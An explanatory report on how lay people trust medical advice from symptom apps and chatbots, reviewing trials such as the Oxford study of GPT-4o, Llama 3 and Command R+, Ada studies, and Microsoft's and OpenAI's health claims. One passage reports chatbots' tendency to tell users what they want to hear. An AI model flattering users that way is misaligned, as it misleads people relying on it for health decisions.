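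In the third experiment, the researchers told people at random that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The label made little difference overall. People trusted the accurate AI answers more when told that they came from a doctor, but the doctor label did not significantly raise trust in the inaccurate ones. Shekar and colleagues suggest that a good answer and a respected source reinforce each other. But they asked eight questions about three kinds of answer, and with that many comparisons one or two can look significant by chance.

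None of the participants had the symptoms they read about, and most were under 50. They rated single answers and could not ask follow-up questions, and they might have acted differently from how they said they would. GPT-3 is also far behind current chatbots. Shekar and colleagues expect the finding to hold for newer models, because these still make mistakes. This seems right about readers, since they have no more medical knowledge than before and newer models write more convincingly. But newer models are also wrong less often, so believing everything they write does less harm than it would have done with GPT-3.

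### An app that always disagreed

*Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* (Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people would change their minds, which ratings do not show. The participants were 494 US residents with no professional medical training. They read about a 33-year-old man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes and decided whether he needed health care or could treat himself. They then saw the results screen of a made-up app, which always advised the opposite of what they had decided.

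People who had chosen self-care saw a diagnosis of psoriasis and advice to see a professional. People who had chosen health care saw the true diagnosis, athlete's foot, and advice to treat it at home. The screen also showed a picture of a young doctor, an AI icon or a company logo, assigned at random. Everyone then chose again between self-care and health care.

Of the 494 participants, 384 (77.7%) switched to the app's advice. The share was 79.4% for those shown the doctor, 76.4% for the AI icon and 77.5% for the logo. Almost everyone remembered which picture they had seen. The doctor's picture may still have had a moderate effect, since within the margin of error it could have changed the share from 77.5% to anywhere between about 70% and 87%.

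Following the app made people less accurate. At first, 307 people (62%) chose self-care, the answer that an expert panel considered correct, but 235 of them switched away from it. Of the 187 who were wrong at first, 149 switched to the right answer. That left 221 people (45%) with the right answer. Little was at stake, because seeing a doctor about athlete's foot does no harm, and the experiment can't show whether people would change their answers as easily over chest pain.

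Switching could have been reasonable. The typical participant was 70% certain of her own answer. If she believed that the app was right more than 70% of the time, and that its mistakes were unrelated to hers, she should have switched. Her mistake would have been overestimating the app's reliability, which she couldn't see. In the audits of real apps described in the Babylon section, typical triage accuracy was below 60%. But 19 of the 34 people who had said they were 100% certain also switched. No app could justify that if they meant the figure literally, so they were probably expressing a feeling more than an estimate.

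The experiment may exaggerate how much people defer to an app. Participants received a small bonus for a correct final answer, and some may have taken the screen as a hint. They also did not enter any symptoms, so they avoided the awkward menus and pointless questions that annoyed the Chinese interviewees. Kopka and colleagues cite a study in which only a minority of users followed a symptom checker's advice to go to an emergency department.

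An earlier experiment with another medical decision aid found that a doctor's picture did increase trust. Kopka and colleagues suspect that these pictures matter only when people see enough answers to judge a tool's accuracy. If so, the pictures should matter little to someone who uses a symptom checker a few times a year.

### Advice that fits what people already think

The mock app contradicted everyone, so the trial couldn't test the effect of agreement. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) tested both agreement and contradiction. Their 81 participants, most of them under 35, each read eight short cases. For each case, they chose among three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and then heard a recommendation from an AI voice. The voice was designed to agree with them in four cases and contradict them in the other four. It was either human-like,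 with audible breaths and an occasional "ähm", or flat and mechanical.

People changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases after a contradiction and in 1.2% after agreement. Agreement raised their average confidence from 4.46 to 5.42. Contradiction hardly changed average confidence, but those who kept their diagnosis became a little less confident, and those who switched were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

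People rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy, but the voices made no detectable difference to how often people switched or how confident they were. The experiment could not rule out an effect on switching, but it did rule out a large effect on confidence. So people may like a voice better and say they trust it more without relying on it more.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues take the lopsided change in confidence as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports existing beliefs. But someone without that bias could react similarly. Suppose she gives her own diagnosis a 50% chance and the two others 25% each. She believes that the AI is right 60% of the time and that its errors fall evenly on the wrong answers. If the AI agrees with her, her confidence should rise to 75%. If it names one of the other diagnoses, she should switch to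 that one and be 50% sure of it, as sure as she was of her own.

Becoming more confident after agreement is therefore reasonable if the agreement is informative. In this experiment it wasn't, because the researchers had decided in advance when the AI would agree. Agreement can be nearly as uninformative when it comes from a chatbot that tends to tell people what they want to hear. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) lists this tendency among the known faults of large language models. Someone who tells a chatbot what illness she thinks she has may therefore learn very little when it agrees.

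#### A nurse, an "AI nurse" and ChatGPT

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, studied epistemic trust, the willingness to accept what a source says as reliable knowledge. They varied both the advice and its stated source, whereas all the advice in the voice experiment came from an AI. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 US adults written conversations in which someone asked for health advice, and told each participant that the adviser was a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

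The advice was either intuitive (it matched common expectations) or counterintuitive but still accurate. For a question about chest discomfort, the intuitive advice was to go to the emergency room, and the counterintuitive advice was to treat acid reflux, because the details made a heart attack unlikely. The other question was about eating eggs when you have high cholesterol.

| Average across the two questions | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | The person should follow it (1 to 4) |
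|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| "AI nurse" | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Intuitive advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

People found the same advice more credible when they thought it came from a human nurse. The "AI nurse" did no better than ChatGPT, so a claim to medical training did not help the AI. The full headline of Dolan (2026), *People trust human nurses more than AI*, a news report on the study, calls the intuitiveness of the advice the most important factor. Intuitiveness did matter most to whether people thought the advice worth following, but for credibility, the source mattered about as much as intuitiveness.

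People rated counterintuitive advice lower whoever gave it, by 0.48 points for chest pain and 0.20 for eggs. Since all the advice was accurate, this looks like misplaced distrust. The mistake is fairly safe for chest pain, because a person who doubts that it's only acid reflux will go to hospital, perhaps unnecessarily.

The reverse case is the dangerous one, when a patient is sure he has heartburn and the app advises an ambulance. The same preference would lead him to doubt the warning. Landrum and colleagues did not test this, since most people already expect the advice in their example to be "go to hospital". They also did not test plainly wrong advice, so the experiment can't show whether people can tell right advice from wrong. Landrum told Dolan that this was the biggest caveat.

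It is somewhat rational to judge a source by whether it agrees with you, because your own opinion carries some information, though not much when you know little. Suppose an app that advises whether to see a doctor is either good (right 80% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time), and a user thinks each is equally likely. Her own hunches are right 70% of the time. If the app agrees with her, she should become about 55% confident that it is the good one. If it disagrees, she should drop to about 43%, so a single disagreement is a weak reason to dismiss an app.

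Participants who said they doubted doctors and trusted their own judgement tended to rate the "AI nurse" as more competent, though the link was weak and Landrum and colleagues had not predicted it. If the link holds up, AI advice might reach people who avoid clinics, but they would also be the least likely to have a doctor check it.

The source label had an effect here, but the doctor's picture in Kopka and colleagues' trial did not. One plausible reason is that Landrum's participants believed a nurse had written the advice, whereas a photograph on an app's screen doesn't indicate who wrote it. People seem able to tell decoration from a statement about who is responsible, so a false statement of that kind would mislead them more than a stock photograph.

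### What an explanation can give a lay reader

Developers may explain surprising advice to help people accept it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) looked at ten commercial symptom checkers and found that they typically explained a result in a single sentence. To compare several kinds of sentence, they showed 750 people in Britain a three-minute video of a chatbot consultation that ended in a diagnosis of either migraine, which most people know, or temporal arteritis, a rare and serious inflammation of the arteries at the temples. The table shows what followed the diagnosis of temporal arteritis, slightly shortened.

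| Kind of explanation | Wording |
|---|---|
| The symptoms that counted most | I think this because you have severe pain in your temples, and your scalp and jaw are painful |
| The number of similar cases | I think this because 8,217 people with your symptoms had this diagnosis |
| What would have changed the answer | If your scalp and jaw didn't hurt, I'd have suggested a migraine |
| None | No sentence |

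Woodcock and colleagues expected people to prefer an explanation that said what would have changed the answer, because people usually explain things to each other by contrast. But the kind of explanation made no significant difference for migraine (P = 0.65) or temporal arteritis (P = 0.09). Woodcock and colleagues treat the temporal arteritis result as some evidence that the wording matters, but it is weak evidence, because a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in eleven even if the wording had no effect. The group that got no explanation had also watched the whole consultation, so one extra sentence may have added too little to notice.

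The diagnosis mattered more. When the chatbot listed the symptoms behind its diagnosis, people trusted the explanation of temporal arteritis somewhat more than the one for migraine. Woodcock and colleagues think this is because pain in the scalp and jaw is distinctive, while many illnesses cause headache and nausea. That would be a sensible way to judge, but the two videos also differed in how urgent the advice was, so the cause is uncertain.

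At the end, 195 people left comments, and 59 of them feared that the chatbot had missed something more serious. Woodcock and colleagues conclude that a symptom checker should show that it has considered the illnesses its user is worried about. This would address a real concern, but a bad app could display a sentence such as "we have ruled out a stroke" as easily as a good one, and that would be dangerous.

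#### Premises that readers can and cannot check

An explanation connects something about the user with a medical claim. If a symptom checker gives the explanation "I think this because your scalp and jaw are painful", the user can check whether her scalp and jaw hurt. If they don't, she has found an error, perhaps a wrong tap in a menu, and can start again. The sentence about what would have changed the answer is even more useful for this, because it identifies the detail she needs to get right. Either sentence also gives her something specific to tell a doctor.

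The patient can't check the medical claim that pain in those places points to temporal arteritis rather than something else. Goldman calls this kind of premise esoteric. The patient also can't tell from the sentence which illnesses the software left out, or how often it has been wrong when it gave the same reason. A doctor reading the same sentence can judge everything except how often the software has been wrong, so an explanation can be a real test for a doctor but is hardly one for a patient.

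The count of 8,217 similar cases doesn't show how likely the diagnosis is without the total number of people who had those symptoms. If 9,000 people had them, 91% had temporal arteritis, but if a million did, the share was under 1%. The researchers used the same figure for both illnesses, though one is common and the other very rare. They chose a large number because people in a pilot had taken smaller ones to mean a less advanced AI. People watching the video could not have known that the figure was invented.

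An explanation may also persuade people simply by being there. Landrum raised this possibility with Dolan and cited an experiment that Ellen Langer published in 1978. People were more willing to let a stranger go ahead of them at a copying machine if she gave a reason, even the empty one that she had to make copies.

Chatbots can also name their sources, which should help more because readers can open them. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested several kinds of explanation for answers from systems that look up documents before replying. Naming the sources increased trust the most, but only for factual and technical questions, and people's trust did not always match the quality of the answers. Some people ignored the explanations when they felt sure of the subject. Readers who notice a source without checking that it supports the answer have a reason to trust the answer but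 no evidence that it is right.

#### Warnings instead of reasons

Zhou and colleagues explained the risks of chatbots to people instead of explaining answers. They randomly assigned 500 people to see either an ordinary disclaimer or a series of cards about what can go wrong. Some cards dealt specifically with health, and some explained how language models make mistakes. The cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, so about two-thirds of the people who saw only the disclaimer trusted chatbots more than the typical person who saw the cards did. The health-specific cards reduced trust further.

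Zhou and colleagues' cards did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on a chatbot. Those who knew more about AI did become more confident, while those who knew less mainly lost trust. People who lose trust in general believe good advice less as well as bad, so the loss helps only if they trusted chatbots too much to begin with. The cards described faults of language models in general, and someone reading an answer about her headache still can't tell whether it contains one.

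### Cues that are hard to fake

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, offer a framework called MATCH for working out which cues an AI system should display. It separates three things that people often confuse: what the model is really like, the cues that users see, and the heuristics, or rules of thumb, that users apply to turn those cues into judgements. What the model is really like includes its accuracy, its makers' intentions and whether it reaches its answers in a sound way. An example of a heuristic is "experts approved it, so it must be good".

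On this account, a cue deserves trust if the developer uses it truthfully, it is relevant to some quality of the model, and it leads users to trust good systems more than bad ones. Liao and Sundar call the last condition calibration. A researcher can test it by changing the quality of the system and measuring whether trust changes too. Shekar and colleagues did roughly this when they compared accurate and inaccurate answers. Trust differed by only 0.2 points, which shows that the wording of an answer is a poor cue.

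Liao and Sundar illustrate the framework with an invented symptom checker, HealthChecker, and two imaginary users. Eric is a patient who likes new technology and knows little about medicine or AI, and Jessie is his doctor. In the example, the developers learn from users like Eric that the app's sleek design and chat window add a lot to their trust. Neither is related to the accuracy of the diagnoses, so Liao and Sundar class them as irrelevant cues and advise toning them down if users start to rely on the app too much.

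In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people said they judged health information by the design of the interface, the length of the text, a visible date and clear language. A date is relevant because medical advice goes out of date. Clear language helps people follow advice, but it is weak evidence of accuracy. Shekar and colleagues' readers found inaccurate AI answers almost as easy to understand as accurate ones, rating them 4.48 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for the accurate answers.

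A cue that works for Jessie can fail for Eric, because she can compare a suggested diagnosis with her own and follow the reasoning behind it. Eric is likely to trust the suggestion because it came from a machine or matches his own guess, and to treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Liao and Sundar therefore expect explanations to guide Eric poorly, and recommend showing him only designs that have proved accessible to people like him. They expect better results from letting him see his doctor's ratings of the app's past diagnoses.

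They are too optimistic about another cue, a certificate from the company's own review board. They argue that Eric's respect for authority would be well founded here. But in their example the board reviews matters such as fairness and privacy, so even a truthful certificate could easily mislead Eric into thinking that the diagnoses are accurate. Patients could make the same mistake about the "Good" rating that inspectors gave Babylon's practice.

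#### Expensive cues

Liao and Sundar also ask how to prevent developers from faking good cues. They borrow an idea from evolutionary biology, that a signal stays reliable if producing it takes more resources than a poor-quality animal has. They recommend that the industry favour cues that take money, time or effort, such as thorough documentation, outside certification and features that let users customise the app. They acknowledge that this could put small companies at a disadvantage.

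In the biological theory, however, an expensive signal must also be harder to produce for those who lack the quality it signals. A polished display of explanations costs the developer of a poor app about as much as the developer of a good one, so it shows only that the company has money, as Babylon did for a while.

A promise to compensate users would cost a bad developer more than a good one if every dangerous miss came to light. Suppose a company promised to pay $1,000 for each. In a million uses, the better of the two invented apps in the opening section would make 2,000 dangerous misses and the worse one 8,000, so the promise would cost $2 million and $8 million respectively. In practice few users would trace the harm back to the app, so a developer could make the promise and pay only a handful of claims.

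An independent test does not depend on complaints. Every developer might pay the same fee, but only an accurate app would get a good result to display. The developer of a poor app could still pay for several tests and publish only the best result, so the tester would have to publish them all.

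## The Oxford trial: 1,298 people using chatbots to judge symptoms

Even a published independent test would not show how accurate a symptom checker remains once a lay user has described the symptoms and interpreted the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured this for chatbots in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study led from the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

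Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a common cold, gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed which of five levels of care was best: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the accident and emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors then read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each scenario also contained details that didn't matter, such as what the patient was studying, so participants had to work out which ones did.

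Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults, matched to the national population, and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different large language model through a chat window, without knowing which one. The models were GPT-4o, then the most widely used, Llama 3, which other developers can download and build on, and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or the NHS website.

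Participants judged up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. They chose a level of care, which counted as right only if it matched the doctors' choice exactly. They also named the conditions behind their choice, and this answer counted as right if at least one condition was on the doctors' list. For comparison, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
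|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag. The four groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. Overall, 43% of their choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency.

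Some of the gap between the models and their users comes from the scoring. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that gave a longer list had more chances to match the doctors' list. This affects the care scores less, because everyone had to pick one of five options. The gap in those scores is much smaller, partly because the models were not very good at the task. Llama 3 alone was right less than half the time, and its lead over the people who used it was not statistically significant.

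### Two descriptions of one headache

In one scenario, a 20-year-old engineering student with no long-term illnesses suddenly gets a very severe headache while at the cinema with friends on a Friday night. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that can kill within hours.

Two participants described this headache to GPT-4o in very similar words, both mentioning terrible pain, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot advised one to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the other to seek emergency care.

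The second participant had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Doctors regard this as an important sign of bleeding, so the difference between the replies was not entirely arbitrary. But a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis, another emergency, so lying down was bad advice for either description. The first participant had no easy way to notice the mistake, because resting in a dark room is common advice for a migraine and nothing on his screen indicated that one more word might have changed the answer.

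### What users left out and what the models got wrong

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information the model needed. Users mentioned further symptoms later in 7 of these 16, sometimes because the model had asked. In a conversation about gallstones, the user did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, details that would all have pointed to the right answer.

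A doctor would have asked where the pain was, but the chatbots mostly answered what users had typed. Several users narrowed the conversation further by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations they gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others they focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply gave a user in Britain a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Someone can spot a foreign phone number without medical knowledge, so this error was easier to notice than the advice about the dark room.

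A few users handled the models well. One person with the kidney-stone scenario redirected Llama 3 after it misread the symptoms, and reached the right conclusion. Another seems to have deliberately withheld some symptoms, then used them to test the conditions the model suggested. This is a clever check, but it risks a worse answer because the model has less information.

Thirty conversations are too few to show how common each problem is. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) describes how even experts find such exchanges hard to judge. Two raters scored twelve of the trial's conversations using a method designed for video recordings, without knowing which model they were reading or whether the user had chosen well. When a chatbot failed to reply, one rater attributed it to a technical fault and the other scored it as hostile behaviour.

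### Recognising the right answer

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases when they had the full scenario, and in about 69 of 100 conversations with participants. Fewer than 35 of 100 participants' final answers contained one. So about 26 cases in 100 went wrong before the chatbot named a relevant condition, and at least 34 more went wrong after it had named one.

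Chatbots can cause the later losses without saying anything false. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have done almost as well, so users' own judgement added very little. A user who always recognised a relevant condition and named only that one would have been right in about 69% of cases.

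A correct answer helps only if the user can pick it out from the others. A doctor can compare "migraine, meningitis, tension headache" with the patient in front of her, but all three sound plausible to a lay user, who will probably choose the one she has heard of or already suspected. When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, two seemed to have treated the chatbot as a person. One of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident", but as in the experiments on wording, confident language was a poor substitute for evidence of accuracy.

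*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found the same weakness when people only had to rate answers. Five physicians and ten lay people read replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written the way patients write them. The physicians rated the three chatbots clearly differently, with ChatGPT best on accuracy, completeness and urgency. The lay people rated all three favourably and hardly distinguished between them. The more accurate and complete the physicians considered a ChatGPT answer, the harder the lay people tended to find it. This is weak evidence alone, because there were only ten lay readers, mostly women and about 25 years old on average, but it fits the Oxford result.

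Oxford participants could partly tell when they were right, since they tended to be more confident in correct choices of care than in wrong ones. They were much worse at judging whether the chatbot had helped. People who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had been no better at choosing care and worse at naming conditions, so even a friend's sincere recommendation can be misleading.

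### Why exams and simulated patients didn't predict the result

Developers often test models' medical knowledge with MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with its users' results. The models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark. In several cases a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

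An exam question gives the relevant facts in medical terms, written by someone who knows the answer, and lists the correct option, so exams leave out both steps at which the Oxford participants lost accuracy. A good score suggests that a model has the knowledge to help, but the trial found almost no link between a model's exam score on a condition and how well people using the model did on that condition.

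The researchers also tested the models with simulated patients, which seem a better test because they hold a conversation. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations. It received the scenario and had to describe the symptoms in everyday language, without medical knowledge. After consulting one of the three models, it answered the same questions as the human participants. The simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the results for real people.

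The simulation overestimated real users' scores and, more seriously, mostly failed to show which scenarios they found hard. When the simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real users of GPT-4o did only about 3 points better at choosing care, and there was no relationship for naming conditions. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten of them chose the right level of care or none did. Real people vary because some forget to mention the stiff neck, some ask only about stress, and some ignore the answer.

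A company can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight, while Bean and colleagues needed nearly two months to collect theirs from real people. But a chatbot that does well in simulation can still do poorly with customers, and a user who reads only safety claims based on simulation has no way to estimate how well it works with customers.

### Would newer models do better?

All three models in the trial date from 2024, and current ones are far stronger. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound and expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, though they doubt this will automatically help users.

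Better models should reduce some errors. They are less likely to fixate on one word or to give advice as bad as telling someone with a brain haemorrhage to rest in a dark room. Their effect on users' own choices is less certain. Suppose a new chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in every conversation, but users still included it in their final answers only half the time, roughly as in the trial. About 50% of answers would name a relevant condition, hardly more than the estimated 47% for the control group. This estimate would be too low if the chatbot also suggested fewer wrong conditions or made clear which one was most urgent, because users would have an easier choice.

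Software that leads the interview, like the better versions in the Google study of Fitbit users, could also prevent some of the errors caused by users leaving out information. Kopka and Feufel (2026) found that prompts based on research into how people make decisions in real, uncertain situations can improve language models' advice on whether to seek care. They add that researchers still need to test how such answers affect users' decisions, which is the step where the Oxford participants struggled.

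### Role-playing and the control group

None of the participants was ill. They were paid a fixed £2.25 to read a description and imagine having the symptoms, and some probably made little effort. A frightened patient would try harder, and could answer questions about her own body that the scenario didn't cover. But the scenario had already put the symptoms into words, which made that part of the task easier. A real patient with a headache might not notice that her neck was stiff, or connect it with the headache. Role-playing could therefore have made the chatbots look worse or better than they are in real use. It is less likely to explain why the control group did better at naming conditions, since they were role-playing too.

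The control group could search the web, so the trial tested whether chatbots help more than what people already use, rather than more than no help at all. This was a demanding comparison because many in the control group used the NHS website, which is free and reliable. Chatbots might have compared better in a country without a good public health website. The comparison is also harder to repeat now, because search engines show AI-written summaries above their results much more often than they did in 2024.

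In a plain summary of the trial, Bean and colleagues write that "we are better off using online searches or our own judgment". That is right about naming conditions, but chatbot users did about as well as everyone else at choosing the level of care, which matters more for a patient's safety. With 600 responses per group, the trial could have missed a difference of a few percentage points in either direction.

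### A German experiment with an app and a chatbot

Researchers in Berlin had already tested whether symptom checkers improve lay people's decisions. In March 2024 they gave 600 people in Germany one case each, based on a real patient's own description. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either the symptom app Ada or ChatGPT and chose again.

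| Right decisions | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Emergencies | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| Self-care cases | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |

Ada improved people's decisions, but ChatGPT did not. The researchers typed in the symptoms themselves, so ChatGPT's users could not have lost accuracy by leaving something out. Most of the difference came from the mild cases. People already tended to see a doctor for problems they could have treated at home, and ChatGPT's advice increased this tendency while Ada's reduced it. Both tools seemed to help with emergencies, but very few participants had an emergency case, and neither change was statistically significant.

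The researchers also watched 24 people use one of the two tools and interviewed them. Some felt overwhelmed by a list of very different illnesses, or by advice that contradicted what they had thought, and decided to see a doctor quickly. This is sensible for someone who can't tell which suggestion is right, but it means that a longer, more thorough answer can lead to more unnecessary appointments.

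The improvement with Ada doesn't carry over to symptom apps in general. The researchers chose Ada because it had done well in earlier tests. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a review of 19 studies, found that the accuracy of apps' triage advice ranged from 11.5% to about 90%. Someone who followed an app from the lower end as readily as people followed Ada would probably have made worse decisions than before using it.

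### Real patients in Portugal

*From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Dias Lourenço and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,470 real adult patients who had used Ada between November 2023 and October 2024 at CUF, Portugal's largest private health care network. Patients reported what care they planned to seek before and after reading Ada's report, and the researchers used medical records and surveys to find out what they did. Three senior doctors then judged which level of care would have been appropriate, without knowing what Ada had advised.

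Among 382 patients whose problems were not emergencies, 29.8% had planned appropriate care before using the app, and 64.4% received it in the end. This improvement looks much larger than the one in the German experiment, but most of it came after patients had read the report. Immediately after reading it, only about 35% had an appropriate plan. Ada had recommended primary care to about three-quarters of all the patients, yet the share who planned to see a specialist rose slightly, from 53.0% to 57.3%.

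The doctors considered Ada's advice on urgency the most appropriate in 77.0% of the cases they judged, so the patients' plans were again much worse than the advice. Something after the report must explain the rest of that gap. The app then offered a button for booking care, such as a video consultation, and many patients may have taken the easiest appointment to get. An easy route to the right service may help more than a better explanation, because it doesn't require the patient to judge anything.

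The study had no control group, so some patients might have changed their plans anyway, for example because their symptoms improved. The doctors also needed clinical notes, so they could not judge the 50 patients known to have stayed at home, for whom missing a dangerous condition would matter most. Nobody knows what roughly half of the 1,470 patients did.

### Microsoft's system and the physicians

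In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* that seem to suggest the opposite. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

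*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the cases work in an earlier version of the study. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding near her tonsils. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors with different jobs. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests that would add little.

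A different language model has the full case file and plays the patient and the laboratory. It gives only what the system asks for, in clinical language, and makes up a plausible result if the system orders a test that the real doctors never did. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and found eight that might be a problem and none that gave away the diagnosis. The human doctors worked under the same rules, so the comparison with them is reasonably fair. However, hard cases like these normally go to specialists or teams, and the doctors in the study were generalists working alone.

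AI systems can now work through difficult illnesses better than a general physician who has the same information, so a lack of medical knowledge probably isn't what limits a good chatbot. Someone with a long, unexplained illness and a folder of test results might reasonably ask a strong model for ideas to take to a doctor. It would be less reasonable to infer much from Microsoft's name, because Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that the best results used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

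The study doesn't measure how well people would do with the system at home. The simulated patient never forgot a symptom, misunderstood a question or got bored. The system could request blood tests and scans, which people at home don't have. Every case came from a published collection and ended in a diagnosis, so we can learn little from the score about how often the system would alarm healthy people. Another language model marked the system's final answers, so nobody had to decide whether to believe them. The Oxford researchers had also used language models as simulated patients, and these did far better than real ones.

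Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. This would show how well the system handles what patients say. To find out whether it helps people at home, researchers would also have to record what patients decided to do after reading its answer, and compare those decisions with the decisions of patients who had used something else.

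## ChatGPT as a health adviser: reputation, test results and reported harm

Anyone can ask ChatGPT about their symptoms, whereas few people can use a research system like Microsoft's. OpenAI made ChatGPT as a general chatbot, and people were asking it about their health long before the company added anything specifically for health questions. By January 2026 more than 230 million people a week were doing so, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), and by July the figure had passed 300 million. These totals include questions about diets, insurance and lab results, so the number of people using it as a symptom checker is smaller.

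Unlike Ada, ChatGPT was not made specifically for checking symptoms. People who ask it about chest pain have probably used it before for tasks such as writing emails or finding recipes, where they could judge the answers themselves. That experience is good evidence of how well it handles those tasks, but they may easily extend the same trust to its answer about chest pain, which they can't judge.

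### The health version

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where a small group of early users could connect their medical records and fitness apps. In July it opened the feature to all adult users in the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company also dropped the separate space because more than 70% of health conversations among people with access had taken place elsewhere in ChatGPT. Users can now let the chatbot draw on their records in any conversation. Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reports that Mac and Android versions are on the way, with no date for users outside the United States.

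Connecting a chatbot to a user's health records could partly solve the problem the Oxford trial found when users left out information. The chatbot could look up a medicine the user forgot to mention. But the records would not include a headache that came on suddenly twenty minutes ago, so the user still has to supply the details that matter most in an emergency.

OpenAI says it does not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment, but it also advertises that its models have become better at triage, or recognising when someone needs urgent care. A user who reads both statements could reasonably take the disclaimer as a legal formality and the advertised improvement as a description of what the product does.

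### What OpenAI reports, and who can check it

OpenAI reports that by January more than 260 physicians from 60 countries had rated its models' answers over 600,000 times. That seems to be far more medical review than any mole app has had. But these figures don't show how many answers the physicians considered dangerous, or how many dangerous answers the models still give. OpenAI chose the physicians, and users can't check who they are.

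HealthBench, OpenAI's own test, is easier to check because OpenAI published it. Outside researchers can run any model on its 5,000 health conversations and dispute the physician-written lists of what a good reply should and should not include. This helps even lay users who never look at the test, because others can catch an exaggerated score. But the test can't measure what people do after reading a reply, which was where the Oxford participants went wrong.

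In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reports asking physicians to write replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians compared these with its models' replies, and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free users had from May 2026, higher than the physicians' on every criterion. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat this comparison without the conversations and the ratings.

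OpenAI also reports that the share of health replies its monitoring software flagged for at least one possible factual error fell by 71% in two months. Users can't tell from this how often the replies are wrong, because the drop could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. The difference matters at the company's scale, since even a rate of 0.1% means a million flawed replies in every billion.

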